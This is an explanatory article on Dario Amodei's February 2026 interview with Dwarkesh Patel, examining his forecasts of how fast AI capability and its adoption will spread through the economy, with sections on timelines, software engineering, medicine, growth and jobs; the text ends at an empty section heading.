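# Dario Amodei on how fast AI will spread through the economy: the February 2026 Dwarkesh Patel interview

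## The interview and what Amodei means by diffusion

Economists use the word diffusion for the spread of a technology into use across firms, jobs and countries, as distinct from its invention. On 13 February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast that artificial intelligence will diffuse faster than any technology before it, but not instantly. He made the forecast in a roughly two-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published it as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

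Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school and later became vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024). In 2021 he and his sister Daniela left to found Anthropic, partly because he thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*. Anthropic's models are called Claude. One of its main products is Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software itself.

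Patel had interviewed Amodei once before, three years earlier. By 2026 Patel had joined the debate himself with an essay on the models' inability to learn on the job, and other interviewers kept asking Amodei about it.

At that first meeting, Patel had asked what to expect in three years. Amodei predicted systems that would be hard to tell apart from a generally well-educated person over an hour of conversation. In February Patel granted that this had come true, but he was dissatisfied because he had assumed that a machine able to talk like that could also take over large parts of office work. He was still hiring people for text-in, text-out jobs that should suit a language model, such as picking the best clips from a transcript.

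The debate over diffusion is about the same puzzle across a whole economy. Models pass tests written for experts, yet most firms work much as they did before. Amodei thinks the models still need to improve and that firms also need time to adopt what already works. Patel suspects that the appeal to slow adoption is mostly "cope", an excuse for what the models cannot do. Others accept Amodei's explanation but think adoption will be slower than he expects and take decades.

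The interview followed several public statements by Amodei about AI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described the good that very powerful AI might do in the five to ten years after its arrival. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios, for its *Behind the Curtain* column, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, less than three weeks before the interview, he discussed the dangers of very powerful AI and argued that there was a strong chance it would arrive very soon.

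### Capability, diffusion and the "country of geniuses"

Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up properly, whether or not anyone uses it that way. For example, a model has the capability to reconcile a company's accounts if it can do so once an engineer has connected it to the right files. Diffusion comes later, when accounts departments leave the monthly reconciliation to it. Amodei told Patel that he sees two fast exponentials, one for the capability of the models and another, "downstream of that", for their spread into the economy. He is more certain of the first. As Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, he expects the technical milestone soon but is less certain when the revenue will follow.

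Amodei complained that some people use "diffusion" as a buzzword for the view that AI is no big deal, which is not what he means by it. He also does not think that the models are already good enough and held back only by slow customers. When Patel described that position, Amodei answered, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across the board). He added that if AGI existed, everyone in Washington would know it. So by Amodei's own account, missing ability explains part of the gap between the models' test results and their effect on office work, and he and Patel disagree about how large that part is.

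In his January essay, Amodei cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the length of the tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. The 50% success rate usually used to measure capability is fine for plotting a trend, but an employer would want a much higher rate before handing over a job. Capability measured this way could therefore rise quickly with little change in most offices, even if firms adopted every new model the day it came out.

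For the level of capability at which he expects the really large effects, Amodei has a phrase, a "country of geniuses in a data center". It sounds loose, but Amodei gave it a fairly exact definition in 2024 and repeated it word for word in 2026. The AI he has in mind meets these conditions:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
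- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
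- The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Only the first condition has much to do with exams. A model could outscore every professor on a written test and still fail another condition because it loses track of a week-long assignment or cannot use a computer reliably. Amodei told Patel that models' limited skill at using computers was one of the things holding back deployment.

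Amodei uses "the end of the exponential", the phrase in the interview's title, to mean the point at which steadily improving models pass human ability at most cognitive work. He does not mean that progress is slowing down, a misreading that SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* also warns against. He described the models' progress to Patel by comparing them to people: they went from a smart high-school student to a smart college student, then began to do doctoral and professional work, and went further still in programming. These human comparisons are about to run out, but Amodei expects the models to keep getting smarter even after they amount to a country of geniuses. He is less sure how much the extra intelligence will be worth once AI has, for example, solved human biology and has only more abstruse mathematics left to do.

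### The timetable

Amodei gave Patel two forecasts and was much more confident in one than the other. He put about 90% on a country of geniuses existing within ten years, and he divided the remaining 10% between two sources of doubt. About 5% covers events that nobody can rule out, such as turmoil inside several AI companies at once, or an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the factories that make advanced chips. Another 5% or so covers the chance that models never fully master work whose results are hard to check. Later he gave the ten-year forecast "99%, 95%", which does not fit his earlier reasoning that unpredictable events alone kept him from going above 95%. The later remark was probably emphasis, since 90% is the figure he gave reasons for.

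Amodei's much bolder hunch is that it will take one to two years, "maybe more like one to three", which he called "more like a 50/50 thing". Counted from the interview, the longer range runs from February 2027 to February 2029. He was answering Patel, who had asked in what year he would no longer care whether his video editor was a person with six months' experience of the show or an AI with the same experience. Amodei replied that the country of geniuses would be able to do that job along with the rest.

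Together, the two forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance that the milestone falls between 2029 and 2036, and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. Someone who held these odds would not be very surprised if 2029 passed without it. But people who repeat the hunch tend to leave out the odds. In its report on the January essay, Fortune (2026) said Amodei wrote that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". He actually wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away and could also be "considerably further out".

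Amodei similarly overstated his own earlier prediction. He told Patel that in *Machines of Loving Grace* he had predicted powerful AI for "2026, maybe 2027", as a hunch that might be off by a year or two. The essay gives 2026 as the earliest likely date, rather than the expected one, and allows that powerful AI "could take much longer".

Both forecasts rest on an idea that Amodei wrote down in 2017 and called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" (compute is the computing power that trains and runs models). According to the hypothesis, clever new methods matter little, and progress comes from a few inputs: raw compute, plenty of varied data, long training, and a training goal that keeps rewarding improvement at any scale. Amodei says he gave the hypothesis even odds in 2019, when he first saw the effect in language models. He is confident now mostly because he has watched the trend continue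 since then, with occasional errors of a year or two. That is a respectable reason, but it is an extrapolation, and it is stronger evidence about whether the models will improve than about how far they must improve before they can do a whole job.

### Why he is surer about code

Amodei hedged much less about programming. He expects models to handle all of software engineering, not just writing code, in one or two years, and he sees no way it could take ten.

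The reason lies in how models are trained. A language model first learns to predict text from trillions of words. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires judging every attempt. A computer can judge code by running it against tests, and a mathematics answer by comparing it with the correct one. These checks are quick and leave little room for dispute, so developers can run enormous numbers of them. Patel objected that text prediction has a publicly known scaling law but reinforcement learning does not. Amodei replied that other companies had published results on mathematics contests in which scores rise "log-linear" with training time, so that each doubling of the training adds about the same gain. He said Anthropic sees the same pattern in a wide variety of other tasks, but he gave no evidence for this.

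His examples of work that is hard to check were planning a mission to Mars, making a basic discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and writing a novel. Amodei expects skills that a model learns on checkable tasks to carry over to this kind of work, and he cited earlier language models as a precedent. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of literary text and handled other kinds of writing badly. GPT-2 learned from a broad range of internet text and began to do things nobody had taught it. Amodei recalled that when given a list of house sizes and prices, the model would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough statistical regression. He thinks reinforcement learning is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks, and that skills are already carrying over substantially.

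Patel pushed back, asking why it should matter so much whether a task can be checked if the models really generalize, since people are good at both kinds of task. Amodei said this was why he was "almost sure", and that his remaining doubt was about a world where models do every checkable task and much of the rest, but not all of it. Such a world might be hard to distinguish from one with slow diffusion, since programming would change quickly while work that depends on judgment would not.

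The example of code is also difficult because, as Patel pointed out, software engineers do things no test can grade. Amodei at first set some of these aside, saying that long memos about a grand vision are the company's job, not the engineer's. Later Patel asked whether "end-to-end" included setting the technical direction and understanding the context of the problem, and Amodei answered, "Yes. I mean all of that." No automatic test can settle whether a team chose the right thing to build, so even his firmest short-range forecast depends to some extent on the carry-over he is less certain about.

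### A forecaster with something to sell

Amodei has a financial interest in his forecast, because Anthropic earns money when firms adopt Claude and benefits from a widespread belief that all of them soon will. Fortune described the January essay as in many ways "a novella-length marketing message", but added that this did not make Amodei insincere. He is aware of the problem, and wrote in 2024 that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", traders' slang for praising what you own. Some of his proposals would also cost him money, such as his suggestion to Axios that the government might take perhaps 3% of the revenue each time someone uses a model and redistribute it.

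Anthropic has more at stake in Amodei's forecast than it did in February. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a firm must file with the US regulator before selling shares to the public. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the filing revealed $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure. Anthropic can hardly pay for these leases unless it gains roughly as many customers as Amodei expects. He will probably still be in charge when the payments are due, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in control indefinitely through a special class of share.

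Many of the figures in the interview are Anthropic's own. They include its revenue, which Amodei said had grown tenfold a year for three years, and his estimate of how much coding models speed up the company's work. When Patel brought up an outside study in which experienced programmers got less done with AI tools, Amodei answered that within Anthropic the benefit was "really unambiguous". He told Patel that if he sees things others miss, it is now probably more because of what he observes inside the company than because of any great research insight. Those observations are good evidence about a firm full of programmers who build the tool they use, but much weaker evidence about a large company that sells food, which was his own example of a customer that adopts Claude Code many months late.

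## Amodei's view: adoption follows capability quickly, but with a delay

Amodei told Patel that a programmer at the food company has no technical reason to start using Claude Code later than a programmer at a start-up. The tool is very easy to set up, and both would use the same model. Yet small start-ups, and individual programmers who are on Twitter all day, adopt each new product many months before large enterprises do. Amodei expects a similar pattern when far stronger models arrive.

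### Two curves, one behind the other

Amodei describes two exponentials, AI capability and its diffusion through the economy, with diffusion trailing because firms can only adopt what already works. His main evidence that diffusion is fast is that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold each year. He expects that growth to slow somewhat but stay high.

When both curves are this steep, a short delay can make adoption look very low. Suppose the useful work that models could do grows tenfold a year, and the work that firms actually give them follows the same path one year later. Firms are then always using a tenth of what is available, and an observer might conclude that they had barely adopted AI when they were a year behind.

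Amodei gave a similar figure in September 2026. At Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he said that only 5% to 10% of AI's potential was in use, according to RT's *CEO de Anthropic revela qué porcentaje de las capacidades de la IA* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg story. If use grew tenfold a year, it would reach that September's potential in 12 to 16 months. If it tripled each year, it would take two to three years. The figure was probably an impression, since there is no agreed way to measure AI's potential, and Amodei was sharing the stage with the chief executive of Salesforce, which builds Claude into its products. The figure can't confirm his model, but a low share in use isn't evidence against a short delay either if use is growing that fast.

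Amodei places his view between two extremes. One is that AI will take forever to spread, so its progress hardly matters. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had already answered a more careful version of this view, that missing data and social obstacles limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence adds very little. He credited this concern to the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias, though he doubted that either fully held the view. He replied that he could think of hundreds of scientific and social problems where a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could act as well as analyze.

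Amodei does not expect the other extreme, in which AI improves itself so quickly that everything changes at once. In what he admitted was a caricature, he described this to Patel as Dyson spheres (imagined structures that enclose a star to capture its energy) going up around the sun nanoseconds after the models start improving themselves. He expects AI to help build better AI, but doubts that the rest of the world could keep up, because intelligence is only one of the things a project needs. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells and animals grow at their own speed however clever the experimenter is. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Laws and habits also change slowly, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.

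He also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people take as long as before on the other 10%, the project runs ten times as fast, and improving the AI's part won't make it any faster. Further gains require removing the steps that still need a person, which Amodei calls closing the loop. He was describing Anthropic's work on its own models, but the same limit applies to a firm that takes a week to approve work an AI did in an hour.

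Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, since AI can also help design faster experiments or a better system of drug trials. He treats only the laws of physics as a permanent limit, and the rest as sources of delay.

### What slows a large firm

The obstacles Amodei described to Patel come from selling to large companies, which he said Anthropic talks to every day. Before the food company's programmers can use Claude Code, its lawyers have to review the purchase. Its security and compliance staff also have to approve the tool, because it can write and run software on the company's machines. Then someone has to set it up for every developer.

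Somebody at the company also has to want the product. In Amodei's example, the company's leaders are forward-looking but far removed from the AI industry. They have to work out what Claude Code is, how it would make the company more productive and why it is worth $50 million. Then they have to explain this to the people two levels below them and plan a rollout to 3,000 developers. The price comes to nearly $17,000 per developer, enough for a manager to ask what the company will get for it.

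After the purchase, a company still has to do what Amodei called "fiddly" work. Someone may have to change security permissions before the model can do its job, or rewrite an old program that checks software before release because it doesn't fit the new way of working. Amodei said the model can do the rewriting, but a person has to tell it to, and that takes time. The company also has to get its staff to change how they work.

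Better models would shorten some of these steps more than others. A stronger model could rewrite the old program faster, and might identify the need for a rewrite without being prompted. It couldn't approve its own security review, though, and that review might well take longer for a more powerful model because it could do more damage. But a company that has already approved Anthropic as a supplier probably wouldn't have to repeat the whole approval process for the next model.

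Amodei thinks a better product shortens the delay. He said many enterprises took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code, and moved much faster than when Anthropic sold them only its API, which lets customers' own software use the model. He still expects some delay however good AI becomes, because even a country of geniuses would not be "an infinitely compelling product".

His evidence is biased because Anthropic's sales staff mostly meet companies willing to talk to them. Programmers are also about the easiest customers for a new software tool, because they set up such tools all the time. The Claude Code example is good evidence that an interested firm will be many months late in adopting a product for programmers. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly a hospital's billing office would adopt AI, and in his January essay Amodei conceded that in some places adoption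 "will take years".

But he doesn't think slow firms can hold back the economy for long. He wrote that start-ups will act as "glue" by making the technology easier for older companies to adopt, and if that doesn't work, they may take those companies' customers. Patel made a similar point in the interview, saying that if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to use the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own company. This argument is most convincing for businesses where most people work at computers. A start-up that wanted to replace the food company would also need warehouses, trucks and suppliers, which a data center can't provide.

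### One year, two years or five

Amodei estimated the delay when Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. He said that once the country of geniuses exists, the trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years to start arriving. He could "even stretch it to five years", but he was skeptical of that. The trillions seem to refer to the whole industry's yearly revenue. In his January essay he imagined about $3 trillion a year going to AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build products on the models.

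To earn that much, AI would have to do a large share of the world's work. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei values all labor at about $60 trillion a year, so $3 trillion is 5% of that. A company could earn that sum by supplying a quarter of all labor at a fifth of what people cost. At the same price, AI would have to do about a sixth of all paid work, including physical work, to earn even $2 trillion. Amodei adds that lower prices would almost certainly increase demand for labor, so some of the revenue could come from work that nobody pays for today.

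The delay of one or two years matches the growth rates Amodei has in mind. He told Patel that a country of geniuses might be compelling enough to multiply revenue by three to five, or even ten, each year from a base of hundreds of billions of dollars, which he said had never happened before. Going from $200 billion to $2 trillion takes one year at tenfold growth, about 17 months at fivefold and 25 months at threefold. Even if it took five years, the longest delay he will consider, revenue would have to grow by about 58% a year.

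Patel suggested that someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away could agree with most of this. "That's just not my view," Amodei answered, and he said it was hard for him to see how there wouldn't be trillions in revenue before 2030. In the slowest case he found plausible, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. That would be 2030, slightly later than he had just forecast. He suspected that it would happen faster.

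The table adds each of his delays to three possible arrival dates for the country of geniuses.

| Country of geniuses arrives | Trillions after one year | Trillions after two years | Trillions after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028, fits "before 2030" | 2029, fits | 2032, too late |
| 2028 | 2029, fits | 2030, too late (his slow case) | 2033, too late |
| 2029 | 2030, too late | 2031, too late | 2034, too late |

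Only three of the nine combinations fit. A five-year delay always misses, and so does an arrival in 2029, however quickly firms adopt.

This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own odds. His hunch gave the country of geniuses only about a 50% chance of arriving by February 2029. If the trillions in revenue come at least a year after it arrives, they have at most about a 50% chance of coming before 2030, and any chance of a longer delay lowers those odds further.

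Amodei may be more confident about the arrival than the hunch suggests, since elsewhere in the interview he spoke of "very high conviction" that it would happen within a few years. Or the trillions may not depend on the full country of geniuses, since he also said that existing methods are enough to generate trillions in revenue without a model that can learn on the job. But in his slow case, revenue stays in the hundreds of billions until the country of geniuses arrives. "Before 2030" is probably another hunch, and a bolder one than he made it sound.

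Four months later, Amodei's expected date for powerful AI had moved very little. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the observed link between more compute and better models, held for "only a year or two longer", which from June means mid-2027 to mid-2028. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reported that by September he was calling exponential progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down". If the industry did slow down, powerful AI would arrive later, toward the lower rows of the table, where the forecast fails.

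### Medicine as the slow case

Amodei used the example of curing disease to show why even a country of geniuses would need time. He asked Patel to imagine an AI that could in theory invent a cure for every disease. Someone would still have to make the biological discoveries, manufacture the drugs, get them approved by regulators and deliver them to patients.

In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected discovery alone to take years. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He was very skeptical that it could fit a century into one year, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

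Amodei is more hopeful about clinical trials than many people, because he blames much of their slowness on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need an enormous study to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that clearly works can get through much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. For an effective new drug, he assumes about a year from start to finish. Patel made much the same argument, saying that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work.

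Amodei worries more about the number of new drugs. He expects AI to find them so quickly that the approval process will get "jammed up", and he wants the US Food and Drug Administration to speed it up. He said regulators built much of the current system for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects.

Vaccine delivery can be quick or extremely slow. Amodei said the Covid vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone. He said the polio vaccine has existed for 50 years (closer to 70, since the first was introduced in 1955), and health workers are still trying to wipe out the disease in the most remote places. He called polio the most difficult case and doesn't expect most of the economy to be like it.

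Neither vaccine is a good guide to how fast an accounts department will adopt AI. Governments treated Covid as an emergency and paid for vaccines in advance, which nobody will do for accounting software. The medical example is also a better guide to when patients will benefit than to when AI companies will get paid. Amodei imagines a model advising a drug company to move one part of a molecule to the other end, and thinks such advice could be worth tens of millions of dollars. The company might pay for it years before any patient takes the drug. Slow approvals could therefore delay cures for a long time with little effect on how soon AI companies earn trillions in revenue.

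### Growth, and who gets it

Amodei told Patel that with AI, the economy may grow by 10% to 20% a year, which would double it in about four to seven years. He also treats that rate as an eventual limit on the growth of the industry's compute, which has been roughly tripling each year. If compute ever became most of what the economy produces, it could grow no faster than the economy itself. He would "tack on another year or two" for robots, so physical work would change a little later than office work.

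Amodei cited *Machines of Loving Grace* as the source of the 10% to 20% figure, but the essay makes a much narrower claim. It describes 20% growth in the developing world as "a dream scenario". Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the natural spread of new technology. His precedent was several East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. Those countries were catching up with richer ones and could copy methods that already worked, which the richest countries cannot do. Neither the essay nor the interview contains a calculation that leads to 10% to 20% for the economy as a whole, and this is the least supported number in his forecast.

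He also worries that the growth will be very uneven. He told Patel it might reach 50% a year in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, while the rest of the world grows not much faster than it does now. He called that "a pretty messed up world". People close to the AI industry would hear about new tools first, which is much the same reason start-ups are ahead of the food company. After five years, an economy growing at 50% a year would be more than seven times its original size, while one growing at 3% would be 16% larger.

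If this happened, his general growth forecast would fail too, at least for some years. If a region that produces 1% of the world's output grows at 50%, it adds only half a percentage point to world growth in the first year. The fast-growing regions would have to become much larger or much more numerous before world growth approached 10%.

Amodei is fairly relaxed about AI's spread in rich countries, where he thinks regulators find it hard to stop anything that is clearly useful and makes a lot of money. His example was the sale of advanced American chips to China, which he has campaigned against. He has less faith in the markets of poor countries, and he fears that someone in rural Mississippi might miss out on the new cures as well. He would like to see data centers in Africa, AI-driven biotech start-ups across the developing world, and philanthropy to deliver the medicines. In 2024 he guessed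 that, with a huge effort, perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving.

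## Which work he expects to change first, and the reports of "three years"

Amodei expects AI to change some occupations years before others, starting with software engineering, followed by other computer work and then physical work. He gave Patel rough dates for when models will be able to do these kinds of work, but no date for when people will lose their jobs. Some people who repeated his forecasts added their own date for job losses.

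### Why software is ahead

AI developers can train models on code easily because a computer can check the results. But in mid-2025, when coding was the fastest-growing use of Anthropic's models, Amodei said on Stripe cofounder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, that he thought the biggest cause was the kind of people who write code. Programmers are "very socially and technically adjacent" to the people who develop AI and are used to trying new tools, so they move faster than a drug company or a traditional retailer. He joked that two hours after Anthropic released Claude Code, somebody had already tried 10,000 different things with it and Twitter had formed an opinion.

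Patel suggested that coding has another advantage in the codebase, the files that make up a program. It holds much of what a new engineer would otherwise spend months learning, and a model can read it. Patel doubted that many other jobs have anything similar. Amodei agreed that the codebase gives the model what it needs, but he found this encouraging for other work, because if reading can replace six months of settling in, a model may not have to learn the way an employee does. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, and that he seldom hears complaints about Claude Code being new to a codebase.

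How far this carries over depends on how much of a job is written down. An insurer's claims department has manuals and old files, but its staff may also know things nobody has recorded, such as which repair shops pad their bills.

Amodei told Collison that code is "maybe an early indicator" of what will happen everywhere else, following the same exponential but sooner. That is hard to reconcile with the explanations for software's lead, because most offices have no automatic tests or codebase, and their workers have few friends at AI companies. These offices may follow the same path as programmers, but the explanations give no reason to expect a short delay.

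His best example from outside software was the drug company Novo Nordisk, which used Claude to write clinical study reports, which present the results of drug trials. A report normally takes about nine weeks. Claude wrote one in five minutes, and a person then spent a few days checking it. If checking takes three working days, the company finishes the report about 15 times as fast. Novo Nordisk is a large, old company, and no automatic test can grade such a report, so the example supports Amodei. But checking now takes up nearly all the time, and a faster model wouldn't shorten it.

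### From lines of code to fewer engineers

Amodei complained to Patel that people had repeatedly misunderstood his predictions about software. He said that eight or nine months earlier he had predicted AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. People took him to mean that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers, a claim he called "worlds apart" from his own.

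He said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and for many people who use its models, but called it "a very weak criterion". Patel had just made the same point using compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Counted by lines, compilers already write all software, but that count doesn't measure how much more productive they made people.

Amodei described a series of stages between the 90% he had predicted and the 90% people thought they had heard:

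1. Models write 90% of the code.
2. Models write 100% of the code.
3. Models do 90% of software engineers' tasks from end to end, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. Models do 100% of the tasks that engineers do today.
5. Engineers take on new, higher-level tasks, such as managing the models, and eventually models do those too.
6. Demand for software engineers is 90% lower.

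His forecast of one or two years is for end-to-end engineering, the fourth stage. He also expects the sixth stage to happen, but he didn't tell Patel when.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, had already reached the second stage. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Claude Code had written all of his code for months and that he had not edited a line by hand since November, though he still checked the code. He expected the title "software engineer" to start disappearing by the end of 2026, with "builder" taking its place, and thought this would be "painful for a lot of people". Cherny is not a typical programmer, but his case shows that someone can stop writing code and still have an engineering job.

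In his January essay, Amodei used farming to explain why jobs can survive so much automation. Early machines made farmers more productive and raised their wages. When machines do 90% of a job, a person can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so the number of workers doesn't have to fall and may even rise. Farm employment collapsed only once machines did nearly everything. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and the share is now in the low single digits.

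He made a similar argument that February on the podcast *People by WTF*, hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath (transcribed by Singju Post, 2026). Amodei said that an engineer who does only 5% of the work while AI does the rest becomes 20 times as productive, and that the argument gets harder to sustain only when AI does around 99% of the work.

This works only if people want much more software. If each engineer produces 20 times as much, companies need the same number of engineers only when customers also want 20 times as much. If customers want just twice as much, companies need a tenth as many engineers. That is the 90% drop from the end of Amodei's list, and it would happen while people were still doing 5% of the work. The order of his stages is therefore less certain than he made it sound. Demand for engineers could collapse before models can do the whole job, or hold up long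 after they can do today's tasks.

Patel asked about this extra demand. He said people reported starting many projects with Claude Code, but he saw no "renaissance of software" with features that wouldn't otherwise exist. Amodei agreed that this was a reason the effects would not be instant, but still thought they would come very fast.

Amodei sounded more cautious with Kamath than with Patel. He told Kamath that models would take over coding first and that the broader task of software engineering "will take longer". He expected models to do that end to end too, but thought people might still design products, work out what users want and manage teams of AI models. He had told Patel that end-to-end engineering included setting the technical direction. The two answers are compatible if the work he left to people counts as the new tasks in his fifth stage. Otherwise, his forecast to Patel was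 more aggressive.

### Other work at a computer

Patel asked about video editing because he employs editors and can judge their work. Over many months, his editors learn what his audience likes, what he likes and how to weigh one against the other. He wanted to know when a model would be able to learn on the job what an editor knows after six months.

Amodei replied that the country of geniuses would be able to do it with general control of a computer. It could look up Patel's earlier interviews, read what people wrote about them on Twitter, study the history of his edits, and ask him and his staff questions. It would then use all this to work out how to edit the next episode. Patel thought something would still be missing, because he had found no way to coach a model over time as he would coach an employee.

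Amodei said the job depended first on models using computers reliably. He cited OSWorld, a benchmark that tests models on everyday tasks in ordinary computer programs. From memory, he put the score at about 15% when Anthropic first released a model that could use a computer, a year and a quarter earlier, and at 65% to 70% by the time of the interview. He said benchmarks are imperfect and there may be harder tests.

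A score of 70% is a big improvement but still far from what an employer needs. Editing an episode involves a long series of such tasks. If a model succeeds at each one 70% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it gets through five in a row only 17% of the time. At 99% per task, it gets through all five 95% of the time. So for someone like Patel, going from 70% to 99% matters more than getting to 70% did. A model that can correct its own errors would become useful sooner than this calculation suggests.

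In the January essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's models had gone from mediocre coders to strong and then very strong ones, and that the same progression was starting in white-collar work in general. He doesn't think each office job needs its own breakthrough. He expects AI to progress from lower to higher levels of ability, which is partly why his warnings concern junior staff.

He also worries that many junior jobs will change at once. Entry-level work in finance, consulting and law demands much the same general abilities, so a graduate could switch fields if a technology disrupted only one of them, but would have nowhere similar to go if AI disrupted all three together. He sees this as one of the main differences from the move out of farming, when people who left the land could take relatively similar work in factories.

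### Robots and work with people

Patel pointed out that a person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control, while AI models can't do so productively. This suggests that hardware is not the main obstacle. He asked whether a model that learns like a human would solve robotics immediately.

Amodei said human-like learning was only one route to capable robots. Models might also learn from video games, simulated robots or practice at controlling computer screens, and then apply those skills to real machines. He also expects models to become much better than people at designing robots. He allows an extra year or two for robotics after the country of geniuses arrives, which, based on his hunch about that date, would bring capable robots between early 2028 and early 2031. He expects companies to take further time to adopt them. He offered little evidence for the extra year or two, and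 he told Kamath only that robotics would happen "at some point".

Kamath asked what a 25-year-old should study to do well over the next decade. Amodei suggested jobs that involve relating to people, especially those that also involve physical work and analytical skill. He also mentioned the semiconductor industry, which has a physical side and needs traditional engineering. Above all, he recommended critical thinking, because people will need it to avoid being fooled by fake images and videos.

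Amodei gave radiology as an example of a job that survived. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would replace radiologists. Amodei said AI had become better at reading scans, yet there were no fewer radiologists, because they now walk patients through the results. That account of the job is doubtful, since radiologists mostly report to other doctors and still read scans themselves. Radiology shows that a profession can survive a prediction that AI will replace it, but it is weak evidence that human contact saved the job.

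Kamath was skeptical too. Amodei had said that India's big IT companies would keep an advantage through their client relationships and their knowledge of how institutions work. Kamath replied that he already used AI to handle some of his own relationships and could imagine software agents maintaining most of them.

In the January essay, Amodei had been closer to Kamath's view. He wrote that moving into physical jobs might buy workers some time, but he worried that it wouldn't be much. Machines already do much factory work and will soon do much of the driving, and powerful AI would speed up the development of robots. He was a little less certain about jobs that depend on a human touch, but still doubted that they could make up for most of the losses. He gave the example of his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy and found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people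 treating her.

He told Kamath that in the long run AI may well become better than most people even at physical work and work that relies on a human touch. His career advice is therefore best read as a guess about which jobs will change later, rather than a promise that any will be safe.

### The forecast of one to five years

Amodei's best-known claim about jobs predates the Patel interview by about nine months. In May 2025, Axios first reported, in paraphrase, his view that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10–20% over the same period. In his own words, he described a possible future with a cure for cancer, a balanced budget and 10% annual growth, but where "20% of people don't have jobs".

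Axios also wrote that the losses might start with employers no longer creating new jobs or hiring replacements for people who leave. Later, employers would replace existing workers with AI. Young people looking for their first job would therefore suffer before anyone was laid off.

Amodei restated the forecast in the January essay, writing that AI "could displace" half of these jobs. A few paragraphs later, he described them as "being disrupted". Axios quoted another sentence from the essay, in which he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of them over one to five years. Fortune reported that the jobs "will be eliminated".

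The choice of verb matters because AI can disrupt a job without eliminating it, as when a junior analyst stops building spreadsheets and starts checking the ones a model builds. Fortune chose the strongest reading, but Amodei invited confusion by switching between "could" and "will" and between "displace" and "disrupt". He never defined how much a job must change before it counts as disrupted.

The dates are also imprecise. One to five years from the first Axios interview is May 2026 to May 2030. Amodei repeated the range in January without saying whether he was counting from then. If he was, the range ends in January 2031.

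He explained that the range is so long because he expected some companies to adopt powerful AI slowly. He suspected that the technology would arrive in much less than five years and would be technically able to do most or all jobs, including senior ones. His forecast for jobs, unlike his forecast for the technology, therefore includes a delay for diffusion. He also complained that some people had missed the range and thought he was claiming that AI was already displacing jobs, which he agreed it probably wasn't.

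### Where "three years" came from

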